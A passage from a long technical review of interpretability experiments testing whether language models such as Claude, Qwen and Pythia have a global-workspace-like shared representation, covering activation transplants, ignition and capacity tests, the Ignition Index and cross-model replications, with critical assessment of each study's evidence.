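He and Wu therefore trained eight models in which one module could read both memories, the source in four of them and the receiver in the other four. That module could compute the answer alone, but the models still gave the hybrid answer in 97% of cases. He and Wu also changed the records during testing in the four models whose source read both memories. The output followed the receiver's memory in 98% of trials and the source's copy in under 1%.

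They could also train the same architecture to relay. They trained two models from the same starting point on the same questions. In each model, the source could read both memories. While training one of them, they scrambled the receiver's answer records in every composition example, so that only the source had reliable information. Both models had intact memories during testing. The table compares them on 512 questions.

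| Measure | Model trained with scrambled records | Model trained with intact records |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 512 | 510 |
| Correct answers with the workspace off | 90 | 119 |
| Outputs that match the donor's answer after an ordinary patch | 512 | 512 |
| Donor's answer after the three-answer transplant | 512 | 0 |
| Hybrid answer after the three-answer transplant | 0 | 512 |

Someone who stopped at the third row would conclude that the models work the same way. As a separate check, He and Wu changed the records in one module at a time. The first model's output almost always followed the source's copy, and the second model's output always followed the receiver's memory. These results agree with those of the transplant.

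Scrambling the receiver's records in only a quarter of the composition examples was enough to produce relay. He and Wu trained four more models this way, and the models gave the donor's answer in 428 to 512 of 512 cases, depending on the model and the test set. A modest change in the training data can therefore determine which of the two computations an architecture with a workspace learns.

Another model hardly used its broadcast. It also had four modules that competed for a shared workspace, but one module could read all the records, and the part that produces words could read the workspace directly. Its task was to answer questions about short stories in which people move around and pick things up. Both copies that He and Wu trained answered every test question correctly.

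Setting the broadcast to the modules to zero changed none of 2,048 outputs, and neither did replacing it with the broadcast from another question about the same story. The module with all the records looked up one fact after another by itself. The network lost 405 correct answers when the output stage was blocked from reading the workspace, so the workspace stored information for output but did not help the modules share it. The network had all the parts that the theory lists, and checking only for those parts would not have shown that the modules did not use the broadcast.

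### When ablation misses a channel in use

In AFGW, the workspace is the only link between modules. A large pretrained model may have several routes for the same information, so He and Wu added a second link between the two reading modules. They trained two such models, setting the workspace to zero in half of the examples so that the models learned to work with either route.

| Intervention | Correct answers of 512, model A | Correct answers of 512, model B |
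|---|---|---|
| None | 364 | 363 |
| Workspace set to zero | 342 | 357 |
| Workspace content taken from another input | 268 | 279 |
| Workspace and second route both set to zero | 120 | 147 |

The models used the workspace's content, but the second route made up for its absence, so setting the workspace to zero made only 22 and 6 answers wrong. Transplanting a packet moved 76 and 134 outputs to the hybrid answer, while random noise of the same size moved 3 and 2. Of the 309 outputs that the transplant changed, 305 passed both the restoring and the installing test.

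This failure is specific to zero-ablation. Replacing the workspace's content with content from another input reduced the two models' correct answers by 96 and 84, so that form of ablation did detect the channel. Their training had included zeroed workspaces but not misleading content.

Pretrained models have no such practice, but they often compensate for damage too, as the backup name movers in GPT-2 small do. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablate one attention layer, a later layer appears to take over its function.

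Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing has to switch on for this to happen. They studied true-or-false questions in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and varied the strength λ of an important signal instead of only removing it. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it is gone, and at −1 it is that of the opposite answer. For most of the later components they tested (68 of 81), the contribution to the correct answer was close to a straight line:

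contribution = a + γλ.

A component with a = 1 and γ = −3 (invented numbers) normally contributes −2, which pushes against the correct answer. Without the signal it contributes +1, so it looks like a backup that has switched on, but it has responded to the signal by the same rule throughout. Of the 68 components, 52 had a negative γ. In such cases, the loss after ablation understates what the ablated component was doing.

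Interactions of this kind also affect patching. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect measured by patching a component also includes how that effect depends on the state of other components. In the indirect-object circuit, this hid some components and made others look more important than they were. A transplant that produces the hybrid answer shows that the model can use the content, but the number of changed answers does not measure how much of the computation goes through that channel.

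### The transplant in pretrained models

He and Wu also ran the content and mechanism tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model with an ordinary transformer design. The model first answers a question about ownership with a name. A second message gives a table of names and locker codes and asks for the code of the person just named. In the recipient run, the researchers replaced the vector for that name at layer 4 with the one from a donor run. The hybrid answer is the code listed in the recipient's table for the person named in the donor run.

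The model gave the hybrid answer in 71 of 128 cases, up from 12 without the transplant, and the donor's own code in 11, up from 5. To test the mechanism, He and Wu restored or installed the attention pattern the model uses to read the table. Both interventions worked in 70 of the 72 cases that the transplant had changed, while random patterns of similar size worked in only 2.

This result covers one model, one kind of task and one route that the researchers chose in advance. The model has already written the name, so it does not count as an unwritten intermediate result. He and Wu did not search for a workspace in Qwen or test whether several modules use the name. Their result shows that researchers can run the tests on an ordinary transformer in which other routes stay open.

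An earlier experiment bears more directly on internal reasoning. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3-70B-Instruct reads a story in which two people fill containers with different drinks, then answers a question about one of the people. When the drinks are beer and then coffee, the model answers "coffee". The donor story uses new drinks, and the correct one, tea, comes first.

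Prakash and colleagues transplanted the vector at the last token of the prompt from a run on one story (the donor) into a run on another. At any layer from 34 to 52, this changed the answer to "beer", which is right for neither story. After layer 56, it changed the answer to "tea", which is right for the donor story. The middle layers seem to hold a pointer to the first drink mentioned, which the model then uses to look up a drink in the current story. The later layers hold the drink itself and only pass it on.

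The pointer appears in neither the prompt nor the output, so this is good evidence that a large model computes and uses an unwritten intermediate result. The evidence comes from 80 cases with the same structure, all of which the model initially answered correctly. It is not evidence of a workspace, because the experiment follows one pointer to one use.

### From a built workspace to an unknown one

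In AFGW, He and Wu know that a transplanted packet can act only through the routes they built. In a pretrained model, a patch may produce the expected answer through a pathway the model does not normally use. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) studied this by planting extra pathways in four pretrained models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they did not change the models' normal answers, but an intervention could activate them. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to identify which successful interventions had relied on them.

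The risk of a false success was greatest when an algorithm searched for the best direction to exchange. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81–100% of the successful exchanges found this way relied mainly on a planted pathway when that pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. Common checks of whether the altered vector itself looked natural did not reliably identify the false successes.

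Results were more reassuring in models without planted pathways. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on subject-verb agreement. When Liu and Chen barred the search from the directions that actually carried the information, about 30% of the interventions that still succeeded showed signs of this problem. Their check can miss pathways in which every neuron stays within its normal range, so the true rates may be higher. He and Wu reduce the risk by transplanting vectors that the model produced on a real input, but they can list where such a vector can go only because AFGW has a closed design.

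The same design limits what AFGW can show about other language models. He and Wu supplied its workspace, its modules and the division of knowledge between them, all of which researchers would have to discover in a model like Claude. Its worlds are also tiny. The main models carried over to worlds with eight objects, people and places, but the sentences still follow the same fixed patterns, and a simple program can work out the answer to every question. Finding that the transplant correctly identifies relay in such a network validates the test, but does not make it more likely that an ordinary language model contains a workspace.

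Running the content and mechanism tests elsewhere requires a vector that carries the content, exact predictions for each way of using it, and a known place where the receiver reads it. The J-space vectors swapped in Claude are already candidates for the first requirement. He and Wu see such representations as the natural next target, but someone would first have to identify the parts of the model that read them.

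## Testing for ignition, limited capacity and competition

Most of the evidence for a workspace in Claude concerns access. For example, exchanging the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" changed the number of legs the model gave. Global workspace theory also predicts how content gets into the workspace and how much the workspace can hold at once. Many computations could have access to the vectors without either prediction being true, so testing these predictions could produce evidence against a workspace even if every access test succeeds.

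### How content should enter a workspace

Dehaene and Naccache write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that ignition in people occurs about 250 milliseconds after a stimulus appears. A stimulus too weak to reach awareness causes only a brief wave of activity in specialised circuits.

Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, writes the prediction as

P(ignition) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(s − s₀))),

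where s is the strength of the stimulus, s₀ is the threshold and β is the steepness. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. If β is 40, raising the strength from 0.45 to 0.55 raises the probability of ignition from 12% to 88%. If β is 4, the same change only raises it from 45% to 55%.

A steep curve is not enough by itself, because it shows only the average response. An average of one half at the threshold could mean that every trial produced a half-strength response, or that half the trials produced a full response and the rest produced none. The theory predicts the second pattern, so a histogram of responses to the same threshold stimulus should have two peaks.

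The theory also predicts a bottleneck. Dehaene and Naccache describe the human workspace as limited to one representation at a time, so a person busy with one task may perceive a second stimulus hundreds of milliseconds late.

These predictions are not fully settled even for people. Rahbar discusses a collaboration between rival theorists that tested 256 participants and found no ignition when a stimulus disappeared. Researchers disagree about whether the theory has to predict ignition in that case.

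In their first draft, Dehaene and Naccache accepted that the J-space has limited capacity, but not that entry into it is sudden, competitive and all or none. They allow that content already in a workspace can vary in intensity, as long as its presence is all or none. To test for all-or-none entry, they proposed showing a multimodal model an image at increasing contrast. Early layers should respond more strongly as contrast rises, while the J-space should switch on at a threshold. For images exactly at the threshold, the distribution of J-space responses should have two peaks. They also predicted that asking the model to hold two concepts in mind should cause interference. Anthropic's researchers later added experiments that address some of these questions.

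### Half of one country and half of another

In the first of these, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model an input that was partly one country and partly another. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a mixture of two countries' input vectors:

input = (1 − α) · e(B) + α · e(A).

The researchers combined each of 16 pairs of countries with each of 40 sentences and raised α from 0 to 1 in all 640 combinations. The model reads country B at α = 0 and country A at α = 1.

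At every layer, they measured how far the internal state h had moved from its value for pure B towards its value for pure A. As a projection, this is

share = [h(α) − h(0)] · [h(1) − h(0)] / |h(1) − h(0)|².

The measure does not use the J-lens, so it provides an independent check on the J-lens results. In the early layers, the share rose roughly in proportion to α. From about layer 38 onward (layers are again percentages of depth), it stayed near 0 or 1 and switched abruptly between them. J-lens readouts also start to be meaningful at about this depth, and they changed in a similar way. A few layers in, a country's name appeared for clear inputs but not for mixtures, and by layer 38 one name appeared even for the most ambiguous mixtures.

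The researchers also looked for two peaks in the distribution of shares. For each pair of countries, they chose the α at which the average response favoured neither, and plotted the shares for all the sentences. In early layers, the shares clustered around 0.5. About halfway through the network, the shares for the J-space part of the state had two clear peaks, near 0 and 1, while many of the shares for the rest of the state were still near 0.5. By the middle of the workspace layers, the range of layers in which Gurnee and colleagues place the workspace, the shares for both parts had two peaks.

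These results resemble ignition, but the experiment differs from the one Dehaene and Naccache proposed. The two weights always add up to 1, so the input never gets weaker. The experiment tests which of two contents wins, while a low-contrast image would test whether a single content enters at all. Mixing one country with an uninformative vector instead of a second country would be closer to their proposal.

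The two peaks also have a different origin from those in the brain. A person can respond differently to the same stimulus on different trials, whereas a forward pass on the same input gives the same internal states each time, apart from tiny numerical differences. The variation here therefore comes from differences between sentences. If one sentence switches countries at α = 0.45 and another at 0.55, then at 0.50 the first has a share near 1 and the second a share near 0. The peaks appear because each switch is abrupt and sentences switch at different points, so they add little evidence beyond the abruptness itself.

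The rest of the model's state also switches abruptly, though the switch is somewhat narrower in the J-space and becomes sharpest there in earlier layers. The theory may predict this, since ignition should also amplify the circuits that first extracted the information. But a network without any shared store could also learn to push an unfamiliar mixture towards the nearest familiar word. Janiak and colleagues had earlier found that middle-layer states stay stable as an input gradually changes, then switch at sharp boundaries. Gurnee and colleagues cite this as a parallel to ignition, but leave open whether the competition for access to the J-space resembles ignition in the brain. Dehaene and Naccache describe the new result as a quick transition to an all-or-none representation, but kept their heading, "Ignition remains to be fully demonstrated".

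### Twenty-five vectors, far fewer ideas

About 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at once in the workspace layers. By most estimates, people can hold three or four items in working memory, so 25 seems too many for a bottleneck. Dehaene and Naccache suspected that this count was inflated because several words can describe one object or scene.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this with comma-separated lists of 80 words. After the model had read only "shark", the readout contained "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". One idea can therefore account for many active vectors.

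To estimate how many separate ideas the workspace holds at once, the researchers compared lists of unrelated words with lists from a single category. At each comma, they counted a word as present if it ranked in the top 25 at any workspace layer. With unrelated words, only about six of the words already read were present at once, and this number did not grow as the list went on. At any single layer, only one or two were present. With a single category, nearly all 80 words were present after the model had read the first few, including words it had not yet read. The model seems to represent the category through the words that belong to it, instead of keeping a record of the list.

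New categories displaced old ones. When eight animals were followed by colours, most of the animal words disappeared from the readout after a single colour. In lists of four 20-word blocks, each category stayed in the readout throughout its block and faded within the first few words of the next. Words could remain for a long time if the category didn't change, so new content, rather than the passage of time, seems to remove old content.

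This is better evidence of limited capacity than the figure of 25. It also fits Butlin and his co-authors' condition that contents of a single stream should compete for room. But their definition of a bottleneck requires the limit to force information through selective attention, and counting what is present does not show that there was no room for more. A transformer has little need to keep old words in the readout, because attention can retrieve them from earlier positions. Gurnee and colleagues point out that human working memory has no such lossless store. The model may therefore be able to keep more than six unrelated words active at a comma but have no need to.

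### Two tasks at once

Asking the model to do two things at once is a more direct test of the limit. Gurnee and colleagues told the model to copy a sentence while concentrating on either two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, or a concept and a calculation, such as citrus fruits and 3² − 2. They checked whether both appeared in the top ten words of the readout at the same token. For comparison, they tested each task in a separate prompt, where the two could not interfere.

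| What the model held in mind | Chance that the second appears where the first does | Same chance across separate prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts | 46% | 53% |
| A concept and a sum | 9% | 29% |

Two concepts appeared at the same token about as often as chance would predict, so they hardly interfered with each other. The concept and the answer to the sum mostly appeared at different tokens. In one example, "citrus" words appeared at the "ook" in "crooked" and the number appeared at the next word, "on".

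The overall decline was modest. The answer to the sum was among the top five words in the readout at some point in the sentence on 95% of trials when the sum was the only extra task, and on 72% when the model also had a concept to think about. The drop was smaller for other contents. Dehaene and Naccache describe this as a moderate loss of performance, but the model never had to state the answer, and the experiment measured only how often it appeared in the readout.

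The results therefore only partly match the theory's prediction. A workspace that attends to one representation at a time should have trouble with two concepts, as well as with a concept and a calculation. Calculation does seem to use capacity that isn't available to other content at the same token, but the model can alternate between tasks over a whole sentence. Shortening the sentence to a word or two would make alternating harder and might reveal a larger drop in performance.

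### Crossing a gap and avoiding a word

Dehaene and Naccache proposed other tests that neuroscientists use on people. One comes from conditioning, in which a person or animal learns that one stimulus predicts another. This learning can happen without awareness if the two stimuli overlap in time, but it requires awareness if they are a second or two apart. The workspace would have to keep the first stimulus active until the second arrives.

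Jack Lindsey, one of the Anthropic researchers, suggested a version for Claude in which the first word of a sequence determines the last. For example, a sequence that begins with "violin" always ends with "river", with a varying number of other words between them. In preliminary results, ablating the J-space impaired the model's prediction when the gap was long but not when the two words were adjacent. This matches the pattern in people, though the reason may differ, because attention can look up "violin" directly and the model does not have to keep it active across the gap.

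The other test asks people to avoid a response that comes easily. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model descriptions, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and asked it to name either the country described or a different one. Across 63 descriptions, they ablated the vector for the implied answer ("France" in this example). Ablating it between layers 38 and 54 had almost no effect on how often the model gave that answer when asked for it, but the model gave it about five times as often when told to avoid it. Ablating the vector for another concept from the same category had a much smaller effect. Between layers 75 and 92, ablating the implied answer's vector made the model less likely to give that answer under either instruction.

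The model seems to use the earlier J-space representation to hold back a word, although it can name the country without that representation. This is evidence of selective control, which is one of a workspace's functions in the theory. It doesn't show whether "France" entered J-space suddenly or displaced something else.

### The Ignition Index

Rahbar tries to reduce ignition to a single number that researchers can compare across models. The study covers 12 open models with 70 million to 9.2 billion parameters. Nine are ordinary transformers. Two are Mamba models, a type of state-space model that carries information forward in a running state instead of attending to earlier tokens. The last is Huginn, which passes its internal state through the same layers many times.

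Rahbar trained linear probes at every layer on seven tasks, such as telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The study varied the signal strength s by masking content tokens. At s = 1 the sentence is intact, and at s = 0 every content token is gone. For each model, task and signal strength, Rahbar fitted an S-shaped curve to the probe's accuracy at layer ℓ:

accuracy(ℓ) = y_min + (y_max − y_min) / (1 + e^(−β(ℓ − ℓ₀))).

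y_min and y_max are the lowest and highest levels of the curve, and ℓ₀ is the layer where accuracy is halfway between them. The Ignition Index is the fitted steepness β, so a high value means accuracy rises over a short span of layers.

As a control, Rahbar repeated the analysis on 11 of the models with the labels shuffled. The average index was 113.1 with the real labels and 11.8 with the shuffled ones. This shows that the index responds to real information, but not that it measures ignition, because a probe trained on random labels stays near chance at every layer and leaves no rise to fit. The index also ignores the size of the rise, since y_min and y_max are separate parameters. A rise in accuracy from 50% to 52% in one layer can get the same index as a rise from 50% to 100%.

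The main finding is that transformers scored higher than state-space models, with averages of 130.0 and 68.7. Rahbar attributes the gap to attention, which can broadcast information between all positions. The scores of individual models give a less tidy picture:

| Family | Index, from the smallest model to the largest |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 104.7, 147.9, 135.3 |
| Pythia | 60.5, 173.1, 175.6, 157.9 |
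| Gemma 2 | 204.0, 183.6 |
| Mamba (state-space) | 111.5, 78.9 |

The smaller Mamba model scored higher than two of the transformers. The state-space average of 68.7 is lower than either Mamba model's score, which should be impossible if the average and the scores come from the same fits. The individual models' scores average about 149 for transformers and 95 for Mamba. This reduces the gap from 89% to 57%, and the comparison includes only two state-space models, regardless of the significance test's result.

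Rahbar predicted before collecting data that larger models in a family would have steeper transitions, but the index fell or levelled off in the largest models. The other prediction that clearly failed was that stronger signals would give steeper transitions. Several models scored highest when much of the input was masked.

Rahbar suggests that weak information either crosses the threshold in one layer or fails completely, while strong information can build up gradually. A simpler explanation is that the fits fail when there is little to detect. At s = 0, the probes have almost no information about the sentence, so the index should be as low as it is with shuffled labels.

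Rahbar expected Huginn to score highest because of its loops, but it scored 111.0, below the average transformer. When measured over its repeated passes instead of its depth, it scored 234.8. Rahbar takes this as support for a refined version of the prediction, but chose the new measure after the original one had given a result contrary to the prediction.

### How wide is a transition?

A fitted steepness implies a width. The curve reaches 10% of its rise where β(ℓ − ℓ₀) = −ln 9 and 90% where it equals +ln 9, so the distance between them is

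w = 2 ln 9 / β = ln 81 / β.

For the average index of 113.1, this gives w = 4.39/113.1, or about 0.039. If the depth ℓ counts layers, accuracy makes almost its whole rise within about 1/25 of a layer. If ℓ runs from 0 at the bottom of the network to 1 at the top, the same rise takes about 0.93 layers in a 24-layer model.

The paper is inconsistent about how it measures depth. Its definition uses whole layers, gives w as a number of layers and takes starting values for the fits from neighbouring layers. But its comparison with the theory and its plotted curves use depth scaled from 0 to 1. The reported widths match neither measure. For Gemma 2 2B, the paper reports 3.8, while the formula gives 0.02. The reported widths may be averages over individual fits, which a few gradual curves would raise substantially.

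If depth is measured in layers, as the definition indicates, most differences between high steepness scores are meaningless. There are no measurements between layers, so when accuracy jumps from one layer to the next, a steepness of 10 fits about as well as 300. If depth is instead scaled, the average transition takes about one layer in a 24-layer model, which is plausible but still at the limit of the measurements' resolution.

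The best-fitting steepness for a jump between two layers can grow without limit, so Rahbar capped it at 300. Of 504 fits, 116 reached the cap, most of them at signal strengths of 0.2 or below, where accuracy was near chance. Each of these is included in the headline averages as 300, so a different cap would change the averages. Without the capped fits, the averages fall to 77.2 for transformers and 36.4 for state-space models. The ratio rises from 1.89 to 2.12, which Rahbar cites as evidence that the cap did not create the gap. The higher ratio gives that claim some support, but removing the capped fits discards the most abrupt transitions along with the failed fits.

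Results from different stages of training give another reason to doubt the index. Rahbar measured two Pythia models at 19 points during training, with 200 sentences per task. The index for Pythia-1.4B stayed near zero from step 4,000 to the end of training, yet the finished model scores 175.6 in the main results. The analyses used different amounts of data, but a reliable measure should not vary this much for the same model.

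### Steep over what?

The theory predicts ignition, a jump in the response as the stimulus gets stronger. The Ignition Index instead measures how suddenly accuracy rises from one layer to the next at a fixed stimulus strength, so even a perfectly measured index wouldn't test for ignition.

The index can be high without a threshold in signal strength and low with one. In one hypothetical network, nothing is readable before layer 12. From layer 12 on, accuracy is 60% at a signal strength of 0.2, 70% at 0.4, 80% at 0.6 and so on. The jump at layer 12 gives a high index at every strength, but there is no threshold because accuracy rises in a straight line with strength. In another hypothetical network, accuracy improves a little at each layer, but only when the signal is above 0.5, so the network has a clear threshold and a low index.

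Rahbar uses depth as a stand-in for processing time and acknowledges that this is imperfect. A test closer to the theory could use the same data, fitting the curve to accuracy at the six signal strengths for a fixed layer. This would still show only averages, since a probe's accuracy is a percentage over many sentences. Looking for two peaks would require the probe's score for each sentence. The tests with mixtures of countries in Claude are closer to the theory because the researchers varied the input at a fixed layer and examined individual cases.

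### Selective access to images

In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) extend the J-lens to vision-language models, which Dehaene and Naccache recommended for the contrast experiment. These models have a vision encoder, which turns patches of an image into vectors, and a language decoder, which combines those vectors with a question and writes the answer. Huang and Wang made a lens for each part. The encoder's lens measures the average effect of a small change to a patch vector on the decoder's final vectors at text positions. It can therefore rank words such as "bicycle" before the decoder combines the image with the question.

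The researchers found that the question affects which concepts are readable in the decoder. With the same picture, one question can make an object's name more accessible, while another can do this for its colour. Changing these concepts redirected the answers to multi-step reasoning questions. The effects were generally stronger when the researchers represented a concept by a group of related words instead of its name alone. They found similar patterns in models of several families and sizes, although the models' internal organisation differed.

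In a model that the researchers trained themselves, concepts became readable early in training, but the model only later learned to select reliably between them based on the question. A readout alone is therefore not evidence of the selection that a bottleneck requires.

Huang and Wang set out to study accessibility, use in later computation, development during training and similarity between models. Their lenses could also help test for a threshold in stimulus strength, which was not one of their aims. A researcher could show the model a faded photograph of a bicycle, raise the contrast in small steps and record the rank of "bicycle" at each layer. Without correction, the encoder's lens gives much the same words for every image, so Huang and Wang subtract the average internal state for ordinary photographs. For a faded image, that average should come from equally faded photographs, because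 otherwise the subtraction could itself make the readout change with contrast.

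## Repeating a finding across seeds, families and sizes

Huang and Wang found similar patterns of access in vision-language models from several families. Those models share no neurons or coordinates, so anyone who claims they have "the same mechanism" has to say what that means. This applies even to two GPT-2 small models trained on the same text from different seeds (random starting points). In the model that Wang and colleagues studied, head 9.9 copies the right name to the output. Heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so in a model trained from another seed, head 9.3 might copy the name and head 9.9 might do something unrelated.

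### What two models can have in common

A list of attention head numbers is enough for a researcher who only wants to describe one model, but most interpretability researchers who study GPT-2 want to learn about language models in general. Trott argues in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) that the field has no clear principles for deciding which other models a finding covers. Trott describes a model by its architecture, starting parameters and training data. A finding might survive a change in one of these but not another.

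Trott proposes five ways in which mechanisms in two models could correspond. The table applies them to induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence. If "Mary Smith" occurred earlier in the text, these heads make the model more likely to predict "Smith" after the next "Mary".

| Correspondence | What the models have in common | Evidence for induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Some component does the same job, wherever it is | Researchers have found them in models of various sizes |
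| Developmental | The component appears after a similar amount of training | They develop along similar paths |
| Positional | It is at a similar depth | They tend to be at similar relative depths |
| Relational | It connects to other components in the same way | They work with a head that attends to the previous token |
| Configurational | It occupies a corresponding region of weights or activations | Trott cites none |

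Trott considers only functional correspondence strictly necessary for two models to share a mechanism. By that standard, a second model shares Claude's "spider" step if replacing a vector that represents "spider" changes the leg count it gives, whatever the vector's layer or direction. The other four kinds of correspondence can strengthen the case that two mechanisms are the same, or show how they differ.

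Similar geometry alone is much weaker evidence. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that the J-spaces of language and vision models approximately match after a rotation, and that video models align similarly. A rotation changes coordinates but preserves the angles between vectors, so "spider" could be close to "ant" and far from "Tuesday" in both models. This configurational match would not show that either model uses "spider" to count legs.

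### Heads that agree on when but not where

Trott tested two of these correspondences on about the easiest case available, "1-back" heads, which attend from each token to the one just before it. If A(i, j) is the attention that a head gives from token i to token j in a sentence of n tokens, its score is

R = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n−1)] / (n − 1).

A score of 0.8 means that the head puts an average of 80% of its attention on the previous token. Trott measured this score in nine seeds of each of four Pythia models (14 million to 410 million parameters) at 16 points in training. The test sentences came from ten short stories.

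In all four sizes, a strong 1-back head tended to emerge around training step 1,000, after about two billion tokens. A single curve that used only the training step accounted for 95% of the variation in each model's highest score. In larger models, the score started rising slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak.

Trott also correlated the training curves of each pair of models. The average correlation was 0.99 for models of the same size with different seeds and 0.95 for models of different sizes. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because any two curves that start low and jump at about the same step will correlate strongly, even if they end at different levels.

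The heads' positions were much less regular. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest heads appeared in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. A researcher who found such a head in one seed and checked only the same layer in another might have reported a failed replication.

Trott measured where the heads attend but did not test whether the models' predictions depend on those heads, which a functional match would require. Trott deliberately chose simple heads and closely related models, since a finding that did not carry over here would be unlikely to carry over anywhere. A workspace is far more complicated than a head that looks back one token, so the regularity of 1-back heads gives little reason to expect the same of a workspace.

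### Circuits at different sizes

In an early comparison of whole circuits, Tigges and colleagues (2024) tracked several, including one for subject-verb agreement, through the training of Pythia models of different sizes. According to Trott, the circuits developed along fairly similar paths at each size. Their results and those of other researchers suggest that many specialised circuits begin to form after 2 to 10 billion tokens.

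Lieberum and colleagues (2023) applied circuit analysis to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. A study of one large model can show that the methods work at that size, but it cannot show that a mechanism carries over between sizes without the same test on smaller models.

Some information may become readable only above a certain model size. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) used a probe to decode which value a prompt had paired with a given item. The probe stayed near chance in Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters. It did clearly better in models with at least one billion parameters, which ended at similar levels. Someone who tested only the two small models might have concluded that language models don't store this information in a form a probe can read.

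The same study looked at a second family, OLMo 2. Probe accuracy rose during training in the models with 1 and 13 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter series had only six checkpoints, ended early and showed no clear trend. These runs partly replicate the probe result, but the researchers did not repeat their more detailed Pythia measurement of where the information lies, or identify how OLMo 2 reads it. The similar probe results therefore do not establish that the two families use the same mechanism.

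### The J-space in Qwen

Gurnee and colleagues studied three Claude models, all from Anthropic, so agreement among them can't show whether the J-space depends on how Anthropic builds and trains its models. Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated many of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They fitted their J-lens on 25 texts instead of 1,000.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
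|---|---|
| Verbal report | Swaps had a weak effect in the predicted direction |
| Directed modulation | Moderate success |
| Multilingual prompts | Both readouts and swaps replicated |
| Prompts with typos | Replicated |
| Word association | Low scores, but relevant words ranked well above others |
| Two-hop facts | Swapping the intermediate worked, but swapping the answer worked better |
| Planning a rhyme | Failed |
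| Arithmetic | Failed |
| Division into layers | Similar bands, but less clean and partly overlapping |

The two-hop result matters most for internal reasoning. One of Nanda's examples is "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", where the intermediate is "France" and the answer is "Paris". In Claude's workspace layers, swapping the intermediate redirected answers much more effectively than swapping the answer, as we would expect if the model had identified the country but not yet looked up its capital. In Qwen, Nanda found prompts on which the two swaps worked about equally well, and the answer swap did better over the whole set.

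Nanda's explanation is that the vectors for a country and its capital may be related by simple addition:

v(Paris) ≈ v(France) + v(capital city).

The model could then infer from "champagne" that the topic is French, infer separately that the answer should be a capital, and add the two. Replacing v(France) with v(China) would bring the sum close to v(Beijing), so the swap would succeed even though the model never looked up a capital. Nanda suspects that the facts Qwen could handle were too easy and included many pairs of this kind. That is plausible, but he proposed it after seeing the result. Harder questions would test it, especially ones whose answers have no such simple relation to the intermediate. The leg-count prompt seems less open to this explanation, since no obvious "number of legs" direction turns "spider" into 8 and "ant" into 6.

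Nanda attributes the failures on rhymes and arithmetic to mistakes in his team's set-up or to Qwen being a weaker model. Until someone tests these explanations, the failures are weak evidence either way. He considers the core claims replicated and is persuaded that models store intermediate results in some shared "cognitive space". But he is not convinced of every detail Gurnee and colleagues report about its structure, and suspects that some may not generalise between models.

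Fitting the lens on fewer texts probably explains only a little of the difference. Huang and Wang fitted lenses for Qwen3-VL-8B on between 1 and 1,000 prompts, and the division between early and late layers was visible even with one prompt. With 100, it closely resembled the pattern from 1,000. The division became clearer as they added prompts, so a lens fitted on 25 texts might make the bands look somewhat untidy.

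Differences in vocabulary can also make two models' readouts differ even when the underlying states correspond. Qwen has single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", and Nanda's team found these in the readout when the model processed ambiguous sentences. Steering the model away from them made it miss some puns and rhymes, although the team chose the prompts by hand and calls the results preliminary. Nanda suspects that English-centred models have similar internal contents that a J-lens cannot show because their vocabularies lack suitable tokens.

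### Tests on smaller models

*JLence*, an informal and unreviewed project, reimplemented the J-lens on a laptop for four open models (two Qwen2.5 and two Gemma 2) with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. It claims to have reproduced five of six main findings, but one of the five is weaker than it looks. On a prompt about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, the J-lens found "Paris" many layers before the logit lens did. The tower is itself in Paris, so a model could produce "Paris" without identifying France.

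A more demanding test swapped the vectors for France and China. *J-Space* reports that after swaps of this kind at ordinary strength (without amplifying the change), Claude gave the right answer for the new concept in 76 of 192 trials. *JLence* also applied the swap to prompts about Germany, where it should not change the answers.

| Model | Probability of "Asia" on the France prompt after the swap | Effect on the capital of Germany |
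|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70% | "Berlin" fell from 48% to under 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90% | "Beijing" stayed at about 0.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 96% | "Beijing" rose to 72% |

The swap redirected the France prompt in all three models, but it was specific to France only in Qwen2.5-7B. In the Gemma model, it seems to have turned European countries in general into China. Two Qwen models are too few to establish a size trend, and the largest of the three models belongs to another family. Size and family both change between the last two rows, so we can't tell from the table which one matters.

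Selectivity is the finding that *JLence* could not reproduce. In Claude, exchanging "Spanish" for "French" changed which language the model named, but the model kept writing in Spanish. In the small models, the same exchange also changed the continuation to French.

The project's ablation results are harder to interpret. In Gemma 2 9B, removing 40 J-space directions reduced multi-step reasoning by 35.6% and routine abilities by 17.4%. Removing random directions reduced reasoning by 31.8% and routine abilities by 42.9%. *JLence* concludes that the J-space is not selective, because reasoning suffered about equally in both conditions. But the J-space ablation damaged reasoning about twice as much as routine abilities, while the random ablation damaged routine abilities more than reasoning. This difference is in the direction expected if the J-space is selective, although it comes from one model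 and the project gives no margin of error.

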